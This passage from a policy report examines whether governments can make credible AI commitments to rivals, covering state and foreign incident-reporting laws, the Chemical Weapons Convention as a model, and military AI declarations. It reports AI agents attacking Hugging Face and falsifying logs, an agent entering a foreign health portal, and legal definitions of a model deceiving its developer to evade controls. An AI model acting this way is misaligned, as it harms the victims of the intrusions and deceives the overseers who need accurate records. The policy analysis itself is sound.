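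The routine can also continue while diplomacy is stuck. In December 2025 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began a planned three-day meeting in Geneva. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and held their final session on the first day. Yet more than 100 governments had sent their returns that year. Somebody in each of those governments still had a reason to write to the others, though this does not prove that the returns built much confidence, especially when so few officials read them.

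In the support unit's survey, 77% of officials saw value in discussing the returns together, but the convention does not currently arrange such discussions. An AI exchange could include them from the start. Each spring, officials could take questions on the previous year's returns, with technical staff from both sides present. The models in the returns would be out of date by then, so their owners might be more willing to talk about them.

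## Whether governments can make commitments for private developers

When officials answer a rival state's questions about an AI return, warn it of an incident or notify it of a training run, they can only repeat what developers have told the government. A government's assurances about a company are therefore of little value unless the government has the power to find out what the company is doing, share that information with a foreign state, and make the company act or stop.

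Suppose the United States promises China that it will report any American AI agent that enters a Chinese government network and have it shut down within a day. To keep that promise reliably, the US government must be able to make the company report the intrusion, pass the information to China without breaking secrecy laws, and order the company to shut the agent down. Even a simple notice of a training run requires the power to obtain information, share it, and direct the company, because the notice becomes false if the company changes its plans a week later.

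### American state laws and their deadlines

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The binding duties on frontier developers come from three states. California passed SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53*). New York settled the final version of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

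All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
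| Deadline for a "critical safety incident" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's. California and Illinois also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In December 2026, however, only California's deadlines are in effect.

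OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for that month's attack on Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have required it to report by 4 August, 24 days after the attack began, and a 72-hour deadline by 23 July, 12 days after. Either delay would have been much shorter than the 84 days that Australia waited in the Medicare case.

But the attack might not have counted as an incident. California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in four ways. Three require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that hurts more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify logs, but lawyers could dispute whether that raised the risk of catastrophe and whether the exception for tests designed to provoke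 such behaviour applied. A quiet intrusion into a foreign health portal would probably not qualify.

The new channel between Washington and Beijing is for serious cross-border incidents, but the only American laws that require developers to report incidents might not cover many of them. These laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so they do little to ease a rival's fear of covert military use.

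Governments do better at getting routine information from developers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Illinois will require the same. Officials could learn something from these confidential summaries about models that are not on the market.

State officials have no clear authority to share incident reports with a foreign government, though. Both laws list who may receive a report: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Officials can choose whether and when to forward one, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. California also couldn't join the incident channel by itself, because the Constitution requires Congress's consent before a state makes an agreement with a foreign power.

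Published documents avoid this obstacle because anyone in Beijing can read them. Developers must post a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These documents are also more believable than ordinary company statements, because both laws punish materially false claims about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

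The Illinois audits will give outsiders more to read. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, no other state requires them. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but it can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company meets its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own safety rules, so a company with weak rules could pass.

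The states have little power to act. California's largest fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees. None of these measures allows officials to shut down a dangerous model.

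### Federal powers and the White House Accord

The United States no longer has Biden's rule on reporting very large training runs. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the replacement, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the new framework, developers can choose whether to submit their most capable models for review before release.

A federal power to stop an AI model exists only in draft bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.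 The FRONTIER Act would be more useful to a rival state, because the Commerce Secretary could stop a model before it caused harm.

As introduced, the same FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead let stricter state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without him. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators and at least 259 representatives will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override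 a veto.

The administration has meanwhile tried to override state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts so far is a statute, so the state laws stand for now. A Chinese official could still reasonably question whether the United States would keep a promise to report AI incidents, since the federal government is challenging the kind of law it would need to do so.

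On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

- controls inside the company that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, and keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
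- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies don't report to the government under any of its four layers. A company could follow the Accord and discover within an hour that its agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems, and the White House might still not know. The Accord may give companies better information about their own systems, but it gives the government none of the three powers.

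The accord also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres that other developers depend on. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The law firm Arnold & Porter sees indirect ways the promises could gain some legal force. Regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice or, if the company is publicly traded, as a misstatement to investors. Customers could write the four layers into contracts. These routes are real but slow, and none would help in the first days of an incident.

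The US government has considerable informal influence over developers. OpenAI, for example, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But a company that agrees to one request can refuse the next, and a rival government can't read an informal understanding the way it can read a law.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission clear powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. The Commission receives the compute notices, can demand documents, and can test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice specifies deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

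The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The AI Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have an agreement that adequately protects it. The Commission would need such an agreement with China before it could share a developer's confidential information there.

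The European Commission can take a model off sale in Europe, but it can't stop an American company from training or using that model in Texas. The EU AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, and largely exempts research before a model reaches the market. The EU could therefore make fairly firm promises about what companies sell to Europeans, but much weaker ones about what they do elsewhere.

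The British government has technical knowledge of AI models but not much legal power over their developers. Its AI Security Institute tests unreleased models by agreement with developers and can share only what those agreements allow. No British statute requires frontier developers to let the institute test their models, or lets ministers withdraw a model because it is dangerous. Ministers can issue emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but that law concerns serious threats to the United Kingdom, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping an AI agent in London that was causing harm only in Shanghai.

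China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. They can also require a company to explain its training data and methods. But the rules exempt research and models that the company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so filings provide little information about unreleased models. The assessments also deal largely with forbidden content.

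China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are by far the shortest. Under rules in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator must report a fairly serious incident within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure within one hour, compared with 15 days in California. However, the Chinese rules define incidents by damage to China's own state, society or economy, so an incident in which a Chinese AI agent harmed only a ministry in another country might not qualify.

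Chinese law largely leaves the government to decide whether to tell other countries about security flaws. Under a 2021 regulation, a company that finds a security flaw in its own product must inform the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may share information about an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a runaway AI agent had used such a flaw, the Chinese government could decide whether to warn the US government, but the developer could hardly give that warning on its own.

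The Chinese government has also shown that it can act against private companies. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The government later fined Didi about 8 billion yuan.

| | Power to know | Power to tell a rival | Power to make companies act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Voluntary reviews, no general duty to report | The president can decide, though federal law protects trade secrets | No AI law that allows a shutdown, only bills |
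| California, New York, Illinois | Reports by law, but for narrowly defined incidents | Only through Washington, or by publication | Fines |
| China | Filing for public services, incident reports within hours, little on unreleased models | The government decides | Broad, with few checks by courts |
| European Union | Documents, tests and incident reports for models on its market | To regulators with a confidentiality agreement | Withdrawal from the European market, large fines |
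| United Kingdom | By agreement with developers | Within the terms of those agreements | No AI-specific power |

China comes closest to having all three powers in practice, and the EU has the clearest set on paper. But if an unreleased model causes harm only abroad, no government in the table has a settled legal way to learn about it, warn the victim and shut the model down.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention brought in private industry

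Governments have made commitments for private companies before. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial goods that private companies make. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore had to cover private factories, and it now does so in 193 member states.

Each member must pass criminal laws that apply the ban to people and companies under its jurisdiction. It must also name a national authority, an office that deals with the other members and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Companies report to their own government, and the national authority sends the declarations to the OPCW. Declarations on the past year are due within 90 days of its end.

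The thresholds depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it.

| Type of chemical | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Notice before a visit | Longest normal visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Large-scale commercial use, such as phosgene for plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
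| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Some of the more toxic chemicals in the top row have much lower limits. In the bottom row, the declaration limit falls to 30 tonnes for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

A company that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year in Ohio for its ink would declare the plant to the U.S. Commerce Department, which collects the industry's data. The American national authority at the State Department would then pass the declaration on to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors could visit with two days' notice and compare the plant and its records with the declaration. They would look for banned chemicals and for signs that the company had diverted material, neither of which requires the recipe for the ink.

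The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets in several ways. Inspectors may ask only for information they need for their task and must keep it secret even after they leave the OPCW. The OPCW grades documents by sensitivity and limits who can read them. Managers of inspected sites can cover equipment or restrict access to some areas if they find another way to show that nothing forbidden goes on there. A special commission handles disputes over leaks.

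About 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and the OPCW has carried out around 240 inspections in a normal year, or about one for every 20 sites. A member state may also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, public or private, but none has ever done so.

Even when a treaty is binding, a government may need domestic law to apply it to private companies. The U.S. Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998, and the Commerce Department didn't issue the rules until December 1999. Inspectors first visited American industry in May 2000, so the United States belonged to the treaty for three years before it could keep its commitments about its own companies.

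That law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, requires the government to get a warrant if a factory owner refuses entry, and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. Any American law that admitted foreign inspectors to AI companies would probably contain similar exceptions, and China would then want them too.

The system works much better for companies than for secret state programmes. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone used a nerve agent of Soviet origin in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Declarations by private factories could not have revealed a hidden government stock.

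### What a voluntary measure could borrow

A voluntary agreement could copy much of the paperwork. Each government could name one national authority for AI, use the same form and thresholds as its rivals, and agree with them on how to classify and store secret information. The authority would also be the natural place for the incident channel's contact office.

Governments could make a voluntary agreement with each other while imposing compulsory duties on companies. Congress could require developers to report any agent that enters a foreign government's network, and authorise federal officials to pass a short list of facts to the affected country. Congress would not need a treaty to do this, just as California did not need one to require quarterly summaries. The agreement with China could then remain a political promise, and OpenAI would still have to comply with American law if either government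 withdrew.

Other parts of the chemical system depend on the treaty. Foreign inspectors have a right to enter private factories because every member accepted the same intrusion. In theory, Congress could pass an ordinary law admitting Chinese inspectors to OpenAI, but it is hard to imagine Congress doing so unless China were bound to admit American inspectors to DeepSeek. The inspectors' legal immunity and lasting duty of secrecy also come from the treaty and the laws that carry it out.

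The treaty also penalizes countries that don't join. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading the chemicals in the top row of the table with non-members, which gave chemical companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join. A voluntary AI measure could not by itself oblige its members to stop selling chips or model access to non-members.

A voluntary measure also would not oblige states to pass equally strict laws. If American companies had to report within 72 hours and Chinese companies only when officials asked, Washington could complain but could not say that China had broken an obligation. Unequal laws are tolerable for incident warnings, because each warning is useful whatever the other side does. They would be a serious obstacle to sharing regular data on unreleased models, because the side with the stricter law would give away more.

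### Global companies, but few of them

A sceptic may say that all this overrates governments, and that a state giving assurances about frontier companies is promising something it does not control. These companies earn money in many countries, rent data centres abroad and can move work between countries. They may also have more influence over their government than it has over them.

Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to close a gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres overseas. A Chinese declaration that covered only computing inside China would have left out the work done on those chips, and an American declaration might have left it out too if the data centre was in Singapore. National declarations would have to cover companies' computing abroad as well as computing inside the country, and the countries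 hosting the data centres would need to report large foreign customers.

The opposing view rests on the small number of companies. Belfield counted only five to ten that governments would need to watch, while the chemical inspectors deal with thousands of sites. Suppose each company has a 98% chance of reporting an incident properly when the law requires it. If eight companies each have one incident, the chance that all eight will report properly is 85%. With 80 companies, it falls to 20%. An official could also know the responsible person at each of eight companies.

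The largest developers would also find it hard to escape government control. They need tens of thousands of advanced chips, large supplies of electricity and buildings that are visible in satellite images. A government can attach conditions to chip exports or data centre permits. It can't easily take back chips a company already owns, but the company will want better ones within a few years.

Most of these companies have no licence to lose, although supporters of this view sometimes speak as if they did. China's filing system comes closest to a licence and applies to services for the public, while the Illinois disclosure statement carries a token fine. Licensing is practical because there are few companies, but a legislature still has to introduce it.

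The small number of companies also gives each one bargaining power. A government that relies on six developers for economic growth and, in some cases, for military work may hesitate to shut one down over a foreign ministry's complaint. In the chemical industry, by contrast, no government's standing depended on a single factory, such as one that made ink.

On balance, the second view is stronger for models that developers run on their own servers. Congress can close the gaps in American law, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would address several of them. The sceptic is still right about open-weight models, because no licence or shutdown order can control them.

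### When one state seems to control its companies more

Americans tend to assume that Chinese companies do what the Communist Party tells them, while American officials can say that OpenAI makes its own decisions. Beijing's promises on behalf of its companies would therefore be more believable than Washington's, but its denials of responsibility for what those companies do would be less believable.

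If China promises that its companies will hold back a dangerous model, the promise is fairly believable because the government can probably enforce it. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American power grid, that same control would make it hard for Beijing to deny convincingly that it knew. American officials can plausibly deny ordering an intrusion by an American company's agent, but they can't promise as confidently to prevent the next one.

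Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, a private group's conduct counts as the state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government that claims tight control over its developers makes its promises stronger but may also make itself easier to blame for what they do. Some governments may therefore prefer to leave the extent of their control vague, even though a confidence-building measure needs it to be clear.

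Each side probably also exaggerates the other's control over its companies. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. Didi reportedly went ahead with its New York listing after Chinese regulators had urged it to wait, so the government could punish the company but had not stopped the listing. American officials who assume every Chinese laboratory acts on orders could mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

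Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt the American account. In November 2026 Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, and Lau and colleagues report that the board did so 11 days after he resigned. Two months earlier, the leaders of six companies had gone to the White House to sign the Accord. An official in Beijing who had watched this might not believe that the same president lacked the power to stop an AI agent, even if the American statement were legally accurate.

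Governments could reduce the suspicion by promising results and letting each side choose how to achieve them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member carry out its duties through its own constitutional process, so an American judge may issue a warrant where a Chinese ministry would give an order. Similarly, governments could promise timely answers to questions sent through the incident channel, whether they get those answers through a statute, a contract or a telephone call.

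Each annual return could also state which laws let the government demand records from a developer, which officials may share them and who can order a shutdown. This would currently embarrass the United States, which would have to report that no official has AI-specific authority to order a shutdown. But Chinese officials would then know before an incident that a slow American answer might come from weak law rather than bad faith.

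## Military AI measures and the general-purpose models they miss

Governments command their own armed forces even when they have little power over their AI companies, so diplomats have concentrated on what soldiers may do with AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York, and the UN Secretary-General published his first report on military AI.

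### Promises about responsible use

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it make ten non-binding promises, including to check that AI weapons are lawful, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators, test each system for clearly defined tasks and keep the ability to switch off any that behaves in unintended ways. The promises cover planning and office software as well as weapons. However, they give a rival very little to inspect. Each state agrees to document its systems well enough for its own defence staff to audit them, but it need not show foreigners anything.

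The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and researchers also attend. The United States and China both supported the first summit's statement in 2023, but neither supported the third summit's statement in February 2026. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

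The UN General Assembly has moved more slowly. Its December 2025 resolution on military AI mainly arranged a three-day "informal exchange" and, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a factual summary of it. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchange, held in June 2026, as the first of its kind under the UN. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but opposed even this modest one as an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

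| Text | What it asks for | Support | Notable absentees or opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training, a way to switch systems off | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Responsible use, in general terms | About 60 states | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More detailed principles, including human control over nuclear use | 61 states | China, Russia |
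| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command | 35 of 85 governments present | United States, China |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Three days of talks | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against: United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Against: United States, Russia, Britain, France and five others |
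| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Against: United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, North Korea. Abstaining: China and eight others |

The nuclear vote, recorded in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, is the oddest of these results. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, even though they had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The resolution did go further than their promise by covering the whole command and communications system, not just the decision to launch.

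### The autonomous weapons talks

The Geneva talks deal with weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A large majority of governments have been supportive for years, and the UN General Assembly adopted its previous resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6 (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

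The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and stalled the same morning. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to the European Union, campaign groups and other observers taking part. Before finishing early the following Saturday morning, the delegates gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference.

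About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to the countries preferring a non-binding agreement. It also lists China among the states open to a new protocol, though China had abstained in New York a month earlier. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

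The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, but told reporters the glass was "half full or half empty" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

Confidence-building measures have an unusual problem in this forum because supporters of strict rules distrust them. In 2021 the United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, but few states supported the idea. Human Rights Watch argued in *Killer Robots* (2021) that voluntary measures would allow widespread use of the weapons. A government that hopes for a ban may reject a useful code because it could replace the ban.

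### Rules of conduct, from warships to drones

Rules of conduct have worked between armed rivals. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided. On two successive days in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan.

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, ships that shadow each other must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They use agreed signals, such as one showing that submarines are exercising nearby, and officers of the two navies meet regularly to review complaints. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or oblige either navy to explain where its ships are going.

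The 2021 CNAS paper, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, proposed a counterpart for autonomous military systems, mainly at sea and in the air. They worried about such a machine meeting a rival's forces in a disputed area. If it fires or crosses a border, the other side can't tell whether a commander intended this. The commander may not have foreseen it, and nobody can call the machine back if it has lost its radio link.

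Horowitz and Scharre's "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for these encounters. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas and a channel for armed forces to ask each other questions. One possible rule is that an autonomous vessel never fires first. A state could announce this rule without waiting for an agreement and suggest that others follow it. Horowitz and Scharre also considered lights or radio signals that show how autonomous a machine is, and areas that autonomous systems would have to avoid.

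States can agree on such rules without disclosing software, because outsiders can observe how a system behaves without seeing its programming. Suppose two navies agree that uncrewed vessels must stay 500 metres away from the other side's warships. A captain with radar can see that one has come within 300 metres without knowing whether an AI model or a sailor with a remote control was steering, or whether the same model also answers customers' questions for a bank. The rule stays the same if the owner replaces the model. Such rules therefore avoid most of the problems that AI causes for inspections and data exchanges, including poor distinguishability.

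However, past behaviour is weaker evidence of what a machine will do than of what a human captain will do. If an autonomous vessel keeps its distance in all of 1,000 encounters, the other navy can be 95% confident only that it breaks the rule less than about 0.3% of the time. A software update could change that rate overnight, while a captain's habits would probably change more slowly. A captain can also understand a general instruction, such as to defend a claim without starting a war.

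Rules of conduct also fail when breaking them brings a military advantage. Older law on capturing merchant ships in wartime assumed that the attacker would stop and search them. In the First World War, submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so their commanders abandoned the rules. Militaries may likewise abandon a rule that an armed drone must wait for the enemy to fire first if the first shot would destroy the drone.

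Agreements between the United States and China have had limited success. The two countries signed agreements on encounters between their forces in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued. Agreements between India and China have worked a little better. They did not prevent deadly border clashes in 2020, but soldiers mostly avoided using firearms. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended that China and the United States adopt confidence-building measures that cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

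### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

The two understandings between American and Chinese leaders also concern conduct, but a rival would find it much harder to tell whether either side was keeping them. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this.

Outsiders have no text of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, only Bessent's television interview. American delegates in Geneva did say that week that the two leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. Trump was less specific, saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations (Mint).

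Bessent gave two different descriptions of the agreement. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would prevent a drone from choosing even a single lorry as its target without a person. Later in the interview, The Straits Times reports, he said that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human being involved, which would allow a general to order an offensive and leave the choice of the next 500 targets to software.

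"Involved" is also vague. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war. Working around the clock, a single team approving 1,000 targets one at a time would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams dividing the targets would have had almost half an hour. A person would have been involved in both cases, and an observer abroad could not have told them apart from the strikes alone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specified which decisions people must make.

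The nuclear understanding is clearer because it applies to one decision that very few people can make. It's also easier to believe because leaders have their own reasons to keep that power. Horowitz and Scharre note that a state that wants human control for its own sake may not need to verify its rival's promise first. But not every state wants human control. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. A government that feared such a strike today could be tempted to build a similar system and keep it secret.

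A rival that doubted a state's promise to keep launch decisions under human control could not check it from outside. The promise is weak evidence, since a state with an automatic system would probably make it too. It also doesn't cover the information the president acts on. If an AI warning system wrongly reported 200 approaching missiles and the president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still control the decision, but might base it on the false report.

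A written promise can at least help inside the government that made it. An officer who opposes automating part of the nuclear forces can cite the Lima statement, but a Chinese or American officer who wanted to cite the Shenzhen understanding would have no text to show.

### What diplomats said they would accept

Puscas's survey at UNIDIR's workshop in May 2024 gives some idea of how governments view such measures. The delegates came from all the UN's regional groups. On the survey's four-point scale, 2 meant low, 3 moderate and 4 high.

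| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Talks between armed forces about uses of AI other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| International expert meetings on AI and weapons proliferation | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A new UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

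Talks between armed forces scored well on both criteria. Puscas suggests this is partly because they deal with high risks but commit a state only to talking. The new expert group scored lowest. She thinks some states feared duplicating existing work, and small delegations may have lacked the staff for another forum.

Puscas treats the results as illustrative, and a larger group might have answered differently. She did not publish scores by country, so readers can't tell whether the leading AI powers shared the enthusiasm for military talks. Support from 20 states without autonomous weapons could raise the average without making Chinese or American generals more willing to meet. The survey predates the events of 2026, which may have changed some governments' views in either direction.

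Military talks would be a sensible place to work out rules for encounters between drones, because both delegations would know how their forces behave and could give them orders. They would know much less about what an AI company was about to release.

### Where the military texts stop

Most of these measures apply only once armed forces start using AI. The table shows how four of them would apply to five cases, if all the states concerned had accepted them.

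| Case | Political Declaration | Autonomous weapons talks | Shenzhen understanding | Incidents agreement for autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone picks and attacks a warship on its own | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the action is "major" | Covered |
| An officer approves a target list from a commercial model | Covered | Not covered | Allowed, since a human is involved | Not covered |
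| An army adapts a downloaded open-weight model | Covered once the army uses it | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
| A civilian spy agency uses a model to break into a ministry | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A company's agent breaks into a ministry without orders | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The autonomous weapons talks are about how a weapon works, not AI as such. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. A language model, meanwhile, could help plan a whole bombing campaign and fall outside the scope of the talks as long as people approved each strike.

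Armies can also adapt commercial models without the developer's permission. In 2024 it emerged that researchers with links to the Chinese army had turned one of Meta's open-weight Llama models into a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's licence then prohibited military use. China has not endorsed the Political Declaration. Even if it had, the declaration's commitments would have applied only once the army took up the tool. No text on military AI covered Meta's release of the weights, which happened long before.

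Whether a promise about military use covers an intelligence service depends on how the government is organised. The American National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, while Britain's GCHQ and China's Ministry of State Security are civilian bodies. The same hacking operation with the same model could therefore be covered in one country but not in another, even though it would alarm the victim equally.

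Neither the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 nor the agent that entered the Australian health portal had a military user. These incidents are among the strongest evidence that an AI system can cause an international dispute, yet a government could have kept every promise about its armed forces without preventing either of them.

Texts on civilian AI don't fill the gap. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI development by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full General Assembly was due to consider it in December. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the resolution explicitly excludes military use. A company can sell the same model to hospitals and to an army, but diplomats discuss these two uses separately.

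### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

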